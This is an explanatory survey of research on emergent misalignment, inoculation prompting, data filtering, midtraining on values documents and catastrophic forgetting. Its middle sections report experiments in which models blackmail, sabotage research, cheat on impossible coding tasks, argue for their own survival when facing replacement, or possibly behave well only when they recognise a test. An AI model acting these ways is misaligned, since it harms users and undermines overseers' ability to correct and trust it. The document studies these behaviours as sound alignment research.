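The interpretation is less certain than the measured results. In Qwen, the high scores of confident words mostly reflected their rarity. High-scoring tokens were also harder to predict, so leaving them out removed more of the training signal than leaving out random ones. The Llama model trained without them was much worse at predicting new examples of bad advice, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 12.5 against 6.3. It may have stayed aligned partly because it had learned less. Each condition also had only one training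 run.

### How often it happens

Emergent misalignment is far from universal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models separately on secure and insecure code and compared their alignment scores, using two random seeds for all but one model. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B scored significantly lower after insecure code than after secure code with both seeds. DeepSeek's score was lower by 3.1 and 4.4 points, and Qwen's by about one point. Three other models gave inconsistent results, and seven showed no reliable effect. The two models with consistent effects are very large, but gpt-oss-120b is also large and showed no effect.

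*Activation Oracles* (2025) trained two models on each of three sets of bad advice, along with ordinary chat data. Only one of the six combinations produced significant misalignment, at 18%. The paper attributes the lack of significant misalignment in the other five to the chat data, but its general test questions could have missed misalignment that appears only under certain conditions, as it did in the poisoned-recipe models.

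In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Earlier work had reported that a little good data quickly restores alignment. When Rao, Gong and colleagues controlled for answer length, most of this apparent recovery disappeared.

Bad behaviour tends to spread further when the model has learned the bad examples more thoroughly. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually rose as training loss fell. They also varied the learning-rate schedule to look for a model that fitted the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no meaningful improvement. One dataset may therefore seem safer than another only because the model has learned it less well.

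*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that, across 12 fine-tuned models, answers tended to be less malicious when the test prompt was further from the training data, as measured in the original model's hidden states. The original models showed almost no such pattern. For three of the four datasets, though, distance was strongly correlated with how open-ended a prompt was, so it is hard to tell which of the two explains the pattern there.

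How far the effects of narrow training spread seems to depend more on similarity of task than on similarity of topic. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), models trained to be bad tutors in one subject were often bad tutors in others, but the bad behaviour spread much less to different tasks, even when the subjects were close. This is a problem for developers who sort their data by subject, because a fault in one subject's tutoring examples could affect every subject the model teaches.

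Using hidden states recorded before the narrow training, Zhang and colleagues could predict 20–50% of the variation in individual questions' alignment scores after it. Much of the variation is still unexplained.

### Naming the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting relies on the fact that a model learns little from answers it is already likely to give. The developer requests the unwanted trait in a system prompt added to the training examples, then removes the prompt when people use the model.

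In their simplest demonstration, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often in capitals. When the prompt included an instruction to use capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

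A hypothetical calculation shows why this could work. Suppose the model gives the first Spanish word of an answer a probability of 0.01 under a neutral prompt and 0.95 when told to speak Spanish. In SFT, the pressure to raise a token's score is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. The prompt therefore reduces the pressure from 0.99 to 0.05. The prompt doesn't make capital letters more likely, so the model still has to learn those from the examples.

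Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from the insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour in each. The prompt's meaning mattered, since one that described subtle errors in the code also worked, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention errors failed.

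The technique can work against a trigger the developer hasn't identified. Tan and colleagues added a prompt saying that the assistant was evil only when the user's message contained an unusual token. After training, the trigger no longer produced much misalignment under neutral system prompts. Prompts that described the assistant as evil without mentioning a trigger were much less effective.

Inoculation depends on the model being able to show the trait when asked. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then inoculated against Spanish about as well as an explicit request for Spanish did, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect than a direct request for capitals. Inoculation can also suppress traits it doesn't target. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish somewhat reduced its learning of capitals,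 and the researchers couldn't explain why.

### Whether the fixes remove the trait

Inoculated training does not discourage the trait when the inoculation prompt is present, so the model may learn to show it under that prompt. Tan and colleagues noticed that they could bring misalignment back with a prompt that only described the kind of code the model writes. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt, then tested the inoculated models with harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The models gave misaligned answers under some of them, while the original model and a model trained on secure code did not.

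The teaching control had a similar weakness. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code requested for educational purposes almost never gave misaligned answers to the standard questions, as in the original study. When Dubiński and colleagues put the questions in a message about preparing class materials, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%.

A strong inoculation prompt may also be a strong trigger. Dubiński and colleagues describe a small experiment by Bejjani (2026) in which the prompts that best prevented misalignment in ordinary use were also the best at producing it when reused at test time. This fits the mechanism, because when a prompt makes the bad answers more expected during training, the model learns less of a tendency to give them without the prompt.

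The source of the training answers affects how much misalignment remains. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on obviously false answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for false answers. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, it later gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of general questions under the training prompt and to none under similar or opposite prompts. When another model had written them, the rate under the training prompt was 21.6%.

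Including written reasoning in the training answers also helped. Under the training prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time after training on another model's ordinary answers, but 3.1% after training on answers with full reasoning. Even with the reasoning text removed and only its empty tags left, the rate was 6.3%. These differences may partly explain why MacDiarmid and colleagues got good results from inoculation in RL, where the model reasons first and then writes its own answers.

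Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the prompt with a small set of added weights. They first train a LoRA adapter to produce the unwanted trait, then attach it to the model, freeze it and train a second adapter on the actual task. Because the frozen adapter already produces the trait, training puts less pressure on the second adapter to learn it. They keep only the second adapter when the model is used.

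The adapters also work for traits that no prompt can elicit. In one test, the training answers were in French encoded with a cipher that the model didn't know. Inoculation prompting didn't stop the model from learning the cipher, because asking the model to use the cipher didn't make it any better at doing so. With the adapters, the model learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher.

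The simplest version of the adapters also left fewer and weaker accidental triggers than inoculation prompting. But versions that preserved more of the wanted behaviour usually suppressed less of the unwanted behaviour and left more triggers. The adapters gave the best average trade-offs across nine experiments, though the uncertainty was too large to say by how much.

In the same comparison, KL penalties gave the worst trade-offs overall, although they had confined behaviours to one persona prompt in other experiments. Riché and colleagues wanted one learned trait to spread and another not to, but a penalty for changing answers to ordinary questions limits the spread of both. Such a penalty is a better remedy when the developer doesn't want the useful part of the training to generalize.

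*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow the range of prompts that trigger the unwanted trait by training the model on contrasting examples. Only examples that contain the trait get the inoculation prompt. Clean examples appear under neutral prompts, unrelated statements and prompts that negate the inoculation prompt. This should teach the model not to show the trait just because a prompt shares a few words with the inoculation prompt, but the inoculation prompt itself could still trigger it.

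### When deleting the examples isn't enough

If bad examples cause bad behaviour, a simpler fix would be to delete them before training. This should be promising for Gemini, because most of its safety-related behaviour seems to come from pretraining and SFT. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that versions trained with only those two stages scored much like the finished models on a range of safety tests.

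A related Google DeepMind update, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, found that filtering SFT data for safety properties often works surprisingly badly. The researchers studied two habits of Gemini: doubting that the year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived agentic test. They trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, which showed neither habit. When the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the trained model acquired both habits. When the answers came from Olmo's original dataset, it acquired neither, so the cause was largely the answers rather than the prompts.

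Next they looked for the training examples responsible for these behaviours. In 734 of the 10,000 examples, either Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's in these examples removed the confusion about dates, but deleting the examples had almost no effect. Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

Deleting examples of a habit removes evidence for it without adding any against it. The researchers suggest that the model still learns the habit from related behaviour in the remaining examples, either because they contain milder forms of it or because they imply the same kind of assistant. A replacement answer shows the model what to do instead.

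The results count against some other explanations. *Subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up traits from another model's seemingly unrelated answers, requires the two models to share the same starting weights, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash don't. A single "Gemini persona" that transfers as a whole is also unlikely, because confusion about dates rose steadily with the share of Gemini answers, while a small share was enough to increase blackmail. In one run, blackmail increased as a result of using Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts from a safety dataset, where at least one of the two answers to each prompt was a refusal.

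A third trait, expressing distress after repeated criticism, depended more on the prompts than on which model wrote the answers, so replacing the answers would have helped little. Even for the other two traits, the researchers don't know which features of the examples left after filtering produce the behaviour.

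## Whether teaching the reasons makes behaviour transfer further

Replacing bad examples with good ones gives a model something to imitate, but the model could still learn different rules from the same examples. Adding the reason for each answer might rule some of them out. Suppose an assistant refuses to break into a supplier's server and explains whom the break-in would harm. A rule that applies only in chats fits that explanation poorly, because the harm would be the same if the assistant had tools.

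SFT can make use of reasons because they are part of the text the model learns to write. If an example answer contains a reason $r$ followed by a response $y$, its loss splits into two terms:

$$-\log \pi(r, y \mid x) = -\log \pi(r \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, r)$$

Lowering the first term trains the model to give that reason in reply to the prompt $x$, and lowering the second trains it to give a response that follows from the reason. The model may then produce the reason and act on it on kinds of prompt where it has never seen the behaviour. A developer can also teach the principle before the examples, so that the model starts fine-tuning already inclined to interpret them in a particular way.

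### A rule about boxed answers

De la Fuente and Conmy tested the idea on a trivial behaviour, putting the final answer in a box. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 150 worked solutions to simple word problems, each ending in a boxed answer. When they then asked the model about other subjects, such as gifts, food and technical problems, it boxed only 10.3% of its answers. The model had apparently learned a rule about boxing answers in mathematics, which fits every training example.

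When every training solution began with a sentence saying that the assistant always boxes its final answer, the rate on other subjects rose to 94.5%. This supports the idea that a stated rule can settle what the examples leave open. But the sentence gives no reason for the rule, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model benefits from learning why a rule exists.

The model hardly needed to practise boxing its answers. In another version, the researchers left the boxed answers out of the loss, so training only taught the model to write the sentence and the working. The rate was 97.4%. Once the model has written that it boxes its answers, it tends to do so. Putting the sentence at the start of a model's answer at test time also made boxing more likely. The sentence doesn't have to come first. In a version with Qwen3.5-4B, it appeared anywhere from the first to the fifth sentence of the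 training answers, and the rate was 95.6%.

A control experiment complicates this explanation. When the opening sentence was "This is one question from a larger set of problems", which doesn't mention boxes, the model still boxed 62.5% of its answers on other subjects. It boxed 44.5% with an opening about always putting in full effort, and 21.5–24.7% with other neutral openings. De la Fuente and Conmy can't explain these results, but they suggest that the first sentence may encourage the model to treat any prompt as a problem that needs a formatted answer.

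Another possibility is that an answer that opens like the training answers is more likely to continue like them. This would explain why every opening worked better than none, but not why the rates differed so much. In any case, the comparison with 10.3% exaggerates how much the policy's content contributed, because the stated policy beat the examples alone by 84 percentage points but beat the best neutral sentence by 32.

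### Different reasons for the same advice

In a second experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy kept the advice the same and changed the reasons for it. GPT-4.1 answered everyday questions that involved animals, such as whether to kill a harmless spider or move it outside. In one version of the training data, the assistant recommended moving the spider because the spider might be able to suffer, and in another because moving it avoids a mess. Each version had 2,500 examples.

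The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on each version and tested it on 200 new prompts, including role-play and creative writing. The model that learned the moral reasons expressed more concern for animals than the one that learned the practical reasons. That model didn't bring up animals where they were irrelevant, such as in requests for help with a software project.

This comparison is well controlled, but a judge scored how much concern for animals each answer expressed, so a model that mentioned suffering would score higher even if it gave the same advice. The result shows that the reasons in training answers carry over to new prompts, but not whether they also change what the model recommends.

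A similar experiment on self-preservation came closer to measuring conduct. The researchers trained models on single answers about shutdown and replacement, then tested them in conversations of up to eight turns. Models that learned to say they wanted to keep operating argued most persistently for their own survival. One of them, acting as a university help-desk assistant, kept recommending itself when the user had asked only for a short incident note. But the comparison training data also argued for keeping the system running, on grounds such as the cost of switching, and a different model had written it. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of argument for survival and provides little evidence about training without reasons.

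### Better explanations of good conduct

Anthropic tested the same idea on more serious behaviour: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on test-like transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptation, which lowered its average misconduct rate across these tests only from 22% to 15%. They had removed transcripts in which the assistant gave in, but the remaining ones didn't always explain why it resisted.

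They then added an instruction to the system prompt, generated new responses, and deleted the instruction before training. The most effective instruction told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty and work openly within established rules. Responses generated with it were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation, and training on them reduced misconduct to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data, the rate fell to about 1%.

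Two of the transcripts illustrate the difference. In one written without the instruction, an assistant that assesses damaged boats weighs its goals and says it won't sabotage a rival system, but mentions integrity only briefly. In one written with the instruction, an assistant explains that altering performance data would be falsification, then plans to object to the unfair comparison through proper channels. The second transcript contains more moral reasoning, but it also demonstrates a better, legitimate way to respond, so training on such transcripts could help for either reason.

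The researchers got equally good results from the chats in which Claude advises users on ethical dilemmas, even though these chats look much less like the test. In one, a person responsible for a power grid's security asks how much of the network the automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude, which has nothing of its own at stake, declines to choose a number, says the decision belongs with the people who run the grid, and suggests ways to speed up their approval.

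Three million tokens of this advice reduced misconduct as much as 85 million tokens of the improved test-like transcripts. Training on the advice also improved results on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a wider range of misconduct. Training on situations close to the test hadn't improved the audit results, so a low blackmail rate after such training is weak evidence of good conduct elsewhere.

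The advice greatly reduced misconduct only when Claude carefully revised the responses. Claude drafted each dilemma, revised it, and answered it under instructions to follow Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Claude then rewrote the answer using the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers skipped this rewrite, misconduct was 19%, only slightly below the original 22%. Skipping the revision of the dilemmas raised misconduct only to 2%.

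The subject and format of the advice can't explain its success, because the unrewritten data had the same subject and format. The rewriting must have added something important, plausibly better reasons. But it could also have changed what the advice recommends, its tone and its thoroughness, and this experiment doesn't separate these effects.

### Putting the principles in documents

Developers can also teach a model principles before training it on any example chats, by training it on article-like or story-like text between pretraining and fine-tuning. This is called midtraining on documents. Kutasov and colleagues, who call it synthetic document fine-tuning, used Claude to write blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other texts about the constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave well. The stories weren't written around blackmail or similar tests. After training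 on these documents and some ordinary chat examples, the model's blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents.

Documents may teach facts about a character better than chats do. Kutasov and colleagues turned each set of documents into questions with answers from the assistant, then trained separate models on the documents and on the chats. The models trained on documents remembered the constitution better and invented less about it, though the gap was smaller on open-ended questions about values. They suggest that a model learns facts about the world mostly from pretraining documents and learns how to use those facts from chats. If chats contain facts the model doesn't know, it might learn that the assistant makes things up.

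Stories can also describe what a character thinks as it decides what to do. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in difficult conversations. The researchers don't know whether this emphasis on psychological health mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

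Learning about the character didn't make the model adopt it completely. The trained models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. This difference remained even after training on good example responses, and Claude Opus 4.5 showed it too.

### One set of cheese preferences, two sets of values

If principles narrow the choice between rules, models taught different principles should draw different lessons from the same examples. Li and colleagues tested this with their method, model spec midtraining, which uses documents that discuss a written description of how the model should behave (a model spec). They wrote two specs that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences. In one, the assistant preferred cream cheese to Brie because it valued affordable things, and in the other, because it valued American culture.

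The researchers trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, each on documents about a different spec, then fine-tuned both on identical chats about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability spec preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The copy trained on the American spec took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Each effect was stronger with both stages of training than with the documents alone.

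The experiment depends on this last comparison. Documents about American values might make a model more pro-American whether or not it later learns anything about cheese. To show that the documents change how the model interprets the cheese examples, the two stages together have to achieve more than the sum of their separate effects. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, calculated this interaction for a trait score $T$:

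$$I = T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{chats}} - T_{\text{documents}} + T_{\text{neither}}$$

Suppose a model scores 50 with neither stage, 55 with the chats alone and 60 with the documents alone. If it scores 65 with both, the effects add up and $I$ is zero. If it scores 75 with both, $I$ is 10, so the documents have increased the effect of the cheese examples.

Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models, each with both sets of values. The interaction was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginally positive in one, and statistically indistinguishable from zero in five. In Llama, it was positive for American values but not for affordability. The reproduction was approximate because some of the original data and scoring code weren't available. It also used one seed per case, compared with Li and colleagues' four. Still, the results suggest the effect is real in some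 models but too inconsistent for a developer to rely on.

### From conversations to an email agent

Li and colleagues also applied the method to agentic misconduct. Their spec for this experiment explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model should be wary of reasoning that the ends justify the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The researchers midtrained models on documents about the spec, trained them on single-exchange conversations that followed it, and then tested them as the email agent facing replacement.

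| Model | Before training | Conversations with written reasoning | Documents, then conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The conversations in the middle column also contained reasoning about the spec, so they are a strong baseline. The table therefore compares two ways of teaching reasons. On both models, training on documents and then on conversations without written reasoning also did better than training only on conversations with written reasoning.

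The benefit for Qwen2.5 is well supported. When Baines and colleagues tested the released models, its misconduct rate was 47.9% without the documents and 3.3% with them. For Qwen3, the rate fell only from 14.0% to 10.7%. De la Fuente and Conmy also tested the released versions of Qwen3, and average misconduct fell from 12.3% to 4.3% with the documents. The whole improvement came from a scenario about removing data without authorisation, where the rate fell from 20% to zero. In a scenario about letting someone die, it rose from 4.7% to 8.7%.

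More conversations can partly replace the documents. Li and colleagues varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer conversations to reach a similar misconduct rate than it did without them. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the conversations had no written reasoning and about 10 times fewer when they included it.

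But at the highest volumes, Qwen3 had almost no misconduct with or without the documents, as long as its training conversations contained reasoning. The test can't detect further benefit when the rate is already near zero, so harder tests might still show a difference between the two methods. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, a follow-up on Gemini 3 Flash, also found that chat fine-tuning was effective and that the traits held up on prompts unlike the training data. Documents may therefore matter most when good conversations are scarce.

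### Explained values and detailed rules

A spec can narrow the choice of behaviour by explaining its rules or by adding more of them. Li and colleagues compared these approaches by writing three specs: one with five bare rules, one that explained the values behind each rule, and one that split each rule into many subrules. The second and third specs were equally long, and the amount of training text was the same for all three.

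The two longer specs, one with subrules and one with explained values, both led to less misconduct than the bare rules. The explanations had a clearer advantage against one fault, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explained values. For Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and zero.

This fits the idea that a model is less likely to twist a rule's wording if it has learned the rule's purpose. But the subrules also worked, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from more detail of any kind. Developers can probably use both approaches, since a spec can include the reasons for a rule as well as guidance on applying it to difficult cases.

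### When the examples point the other way

In the cheese experiment, the examples fitted both sets of values, so the documents only had to favour one set over the other. Real training data are less consistent, and Baines and colleagues examined what happens when some examples contradict the documents. They invented a shipping business in which the model assigns crews to trading runs, either by choosing the cheapest crew or by following a detailed charter under which price doesn't matter.

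They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about one of these motives, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments where both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model trained on profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. So far, the results support the hypothesis.

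The researchers then replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with examples that favoured the opposite motive. The rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%, and the rate of choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%. In ordinary chats, the charter model still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as much as before, so a developer who asked only about its values would have missed the change.

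This result isn't quite a refutation, because the original examples left the motive open and the 164 new ones contained evidence about it, so it's reasonable for the model to learn from them. The experiment shows that the documents settled the motive when the examples left it open, but did little to hold the model to the principle once a few examples contradicted it. This matters in practice because large training sets usually contain some mistakes.

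Li and colleagues' method was somewhat more robust, though it still weakened. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the conversations for Qwen2.5 with ones that violated the spec, misconduct rose from 6% to 31%. With the same mixture but no documents, the misconduct rate was 65%. When a fifth of the conversations violated the spec, the model trained with the documents misbehaved about as much as it had before any of this training.

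Baines and colleagues also tested whether models would follow rules that appeared in the documents but not in the examples. The charter had seven clauses that could decide an assignment, and the examples demonstrated five of them. On the other two, the documents raised GLM's compliance from 19% to 53%, and a smaller Gemma model's from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when they replaced the documents' worked cases of these two clauses with descriptions. Much of the apparent learning from principles may therefore be learning from examples inside the documents.

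These clauses are a poor test of whether models can reason from values, though. One of them settles ties by registry rank, which nobody could work out from the charter's loosely egalitarian aims. A model has to remember an arbitrary rule like this, whereas it can recognise new forms of cruelty if it understands why cruelty is wrong. The weak transfer is stronger evidence against relying on documents to teach a long list of rules than against explaining the reasons for them.

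### OpenAI's negative result

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a larger experiment with less encouraging results. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of the company's o4-mini reasoning model on 340 million tokens of articles and stories in which an AI chooses to behave well. They trained a second copy on a similar amount of text about AIs that behave badly, and gave a third copy neither kind of text. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, without any safety training.

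As expected, the copy trained on documents about good conduct scored highest on multiple-choice questions about what an AI should do in similar situations, and the copy trained on bad conduct scored lowest. The differences were smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook, which were somewhat less similar to the documents.

In chats, both kinds of documents left the model at least as well behaved as the copy trained on neither. Confusingly, on most tests it made little difference whether the AIs in the documents had behaved well or badly, and on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being, the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better. On agentic tests, which checked for misconduct such as secretly breaking rules and cheating on impossible programming problems, the three copies' average scores didn't differ significantly.

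These findings seem to conflict with the successes at Anthropic, but the experiments differ in several ways.

| Study | Content of the documents | Training afterwards | Effect on agentic tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution, and stories about well-behaved AIs | A small set of ordinary chats | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% |
| Li and colleagues | A spec about self-preservation and the reasons behind it | Conversations that follow the spec | Misconduct fell to 5% and 7% |
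| OpenAI | Fictional AIs that choose to behave well | Extensive reasoning training without safety examples | No significant average difference |

OpenAI's documents did give reasons, since they explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. Stories about well-behaved AIs can also help, as Kutasov and colleagues reduced misconduct with 14 million tokens of them. Anthropic's larger collection differed more clearly because it described in detail a character whose name the model would later use. OpenAI's documents were about assorted fictional AIs, and nothing afterwards identified the model as one of them.

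The later training is another likely cause. Li and colleagues followed their documents with conversations that applied the same principles, while OpenAI's model saw no such examples. OpenAI also used much more training on reasoning, and an experiment by Baines and colleagues suggests that RL can weaken the influence of documents. In a Gemma model, charter documents produced a 34% gain in charter-following when SFT on ambiguous assignments came next, but only an 8% difference when RL without written reasoning came next instead. Models that did reason in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew. Anthropic's improvements did persist through RL, but that RL rewarded harmless behaviour.

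The choice of tests also makes the disagreement look larger than it is. In a blackmail scenario among OpenAI's chat tests, the copy trained on good conduct behaved better than both of the others. Both companies therefore found an improvement in the behaviour that Anthropic measured most closely. They differ on how far the improvement spreads, since Anthropic also found gains on its broader audit. None of these studies varied the documents, the model and the later training one at a time, so it's unclear which difference matters most.

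### Data quality, length and recognition of tests

Better data of any kind might explain some of the results that researchers attribute to reasons. In a shorter account, Kutasov and colleagues say they rewrote the responses to include deliberation about values, and they conclude that admirable reasoning works better than good actions alone. But according to their full account, the instructions they used also encouraged honesty, openness and deference to human decisions, which could have improved the assistant's choices as well as its explanations. A cleaner test would keep every action the same and change only the reasons, as the animal experiment did, and then measure what the model does as an agent.

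Length is a less convincing explanation for Anthropic's results. The successful advice data contained about a tenth as many tokens as the transcripts that reduced misconduct only to 15%. Anthropic's researchers also repeated some comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and got similar results, although individual transcripts could still differ in length. But in the boxing experiment, adding neutral sentences helped, so extra text can help even when its meaning is irrelevant. Li and colleagues' two longer specs both beat the short one, so the amount of detail probably explains part of that improvement too.

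It's harder to rule out that the trained models have become better at recognising tests. A model that has read a lot about AI safety may notice that an email about an affair, arriving just before its shutdown, looks like part of a test. It could then behave well in the test without being any safer in ordinary use. OpenAI raises this possibility and leaves it to future work. Its results give some reason for concern, because documents about badly behaved AIs improved conduct in several chat tests, and it's very unlikely that they did so by giving the model good behaviour to imitate. OpenAI's preferred explanation is that both kinds of documents made AI conduct more prominent to the model, which could help it behave well or only help it recognise a test.

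Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the models in Anthropic's experiments, finished pretraining before the company published its blackmail scenario, so their pretraining data couldn't have included it. According to Kutasov and colleagues, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, but the data for any model pretrained after the scenario's publication may have included descriptions of it and of the right response. The experimental models could still have inferred that they were being tested. One of them, after training on the advice data, wrote out its options and rejected blackmail because it would violate someone's privacy and because the company had the right to replace the model. The training was meant to teach this kind of reasoning, but a single transcript can't show how often it decided the outcome.

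## Catastrophic forgetting: how a network loses an earlier task

Later training can undo whatever a model has learned, because it changes the same weights. In the late 1980s, researchers discovered how severe this can be when they trained small neural networks on one task after another to test whether such networks could model human memory.

### Forgetting how to add one

French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, describes an experiment in which McCloskey and Cohen (1989) taught a small network to add. They first trained it on the 17 single-digit sums that include a one, until it answered all of them correctly, and then on the 17 that include a two. Accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of training on the twos, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. At first, accuracy fell even on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both training sets.

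People forget too, but more gradually. In a 1959 study by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first pairs faded slowly as they learned the new ones. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, its memory of the first pairs collapsed. Researchers already knew that new learning disturbed old learning in these networks, but not that it could do so this quickly and completely.

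The problem also appeared outside arithmetic and in other network designs. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, tested a series of networks on standard memory tasks and found that they rapidly forgot well-learned items as they studied new ones. He also found that further learning could make a network worse at distinguishing studied items from unstudied ones.

According to French, the early experiments used a strict test that counted a pattern as forgotten if any output unit was more than 0.5 from its correct value. A network could therefore fail completely while keeping much of what it had learned, so Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long a network took to relearn the old material. Networks that seemed to have forgotten everything often relearned it very quickly, though later work found cases where the loss was more severe. Researchers now face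 the same question of whether a language model has lost an ability or only stopped using it.

### The stability-plasticity trade-off

A system that keeps learning needs both plasticity, the ability to learn from new examples, and stability, the ability to retain what it learned from old ones. The difficulty of having both is called the stability-plasticity trade-off. A lookup table that stores each sum in its own cell is perfectly stable, because adding an entry for 2 + 7 doesn't affect the entry for 1 + 7, but it can't answer a sum that nobody has entered. A neural network uses the same weights for every sum. This often lets it answer new sums, but it also means that training it on one sum can spoil its answer to another.

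Forgetting and transfer therefore have the same cause. Ren and Sutherland's formula implies that a training step on one prompt also changes the model's answers to other prompts that rely on the same weights, which can improve an existing ability or damage it.

Most early remedies tried to make old and new patterns overlap less inside the network. French's method, activation sharpening, slightly increased the activity of the most active hidden units and reduced the activity of the rest, so that each pattern relied on only a few units. This greatly reduced forgetting as long as there weren't too many patterns. But networks that represent each pattern with so few units are worse at generalizing to new examples.

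A network can also become too stable. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on how AI systems could keep learning after their initial training, distinguishes forgetting from loss of plasticity, in which earlier training makes a network worse at learning later tasks. Common techniques such as weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, can substantially reduce this loss.

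### A network with two weights

Forgetting can occur in a network with only two weights, whose output is

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

Task A is to output 1 for the input (1, 1), and task B is to output 0 for the input (1, 0). Both weights start at zero. Training on A raises them equally, because both inputs are 1, and stops at $w = (0.5, 0.5)$. The output on A is then correct, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

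Suppose the network then trains on B alone. At first it outputs 0.5 instead of 0. Only $w_1$ contributes to this error, since $x_2$ is zero, so training lowers $w_1$ to 0 and leaves $w_2$ at 0.5. The network has learned B, but its output on A has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

The network could have learned B without forgetting A, because the weights (0, 1) solve both tasks. Training that alternates between the tasks finds these weights. Each step on B lowers $w_1$, and the next step on A raises both weights to make up the difference. If each step subtracts half the gradient from the weights, they reach (0.375, 0.625) after one round and about (0.28, 0.72) after two, and they continue towards (0, 1). The network had enough capacity for both tasks, so the forgetting came from the order of training.

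The forgetting also came from the particular solution to A that the network had found. Any two weights that add up to 1 solve A, including (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), so a test on A can't distinguish them. If the network had started at (0, 1), training on B would have changed nothing, because its output on B would already have been correct. This is another case of underspecification, where two models can perform equally well on a task but differ in how well that performance will survive later training.

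### Replay and separate parameters

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes examples of the old task into training on the new one. In the two-weight network, training on B alone never changes $w_2$, but replaying A adds a gradient that increases it.

Biology provided some of the motivation. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) proposes that the brain first stores new memories through changes in the hippocampus. The hippocampus can then reinstate them, so that the neocortex learns them gradually, in between other experiences.

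French describes an experiment on rats in which the order of learning had a similar effect. Some rats learned that food came 40 seconds into each trial, then 8 seconds, then 40 again. They learned the 40-second interval no faster the second time, as if nothing remained of the original learning. Other rats learned both intervals together and could later switch quickly between them. French adds that a simple neural network would behave almost exactly this way.

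Replay requires the developer to have the old data, and the amount of data to store and repeat grows with the number of tasks. Developers can avoid this by having the network generate its own answers before the new training begins, then mixing them into the new training data. Researchers tried this with small networks in the 1990s, and the language-model version has become important for explaining why some training data cause less forgetting than others.

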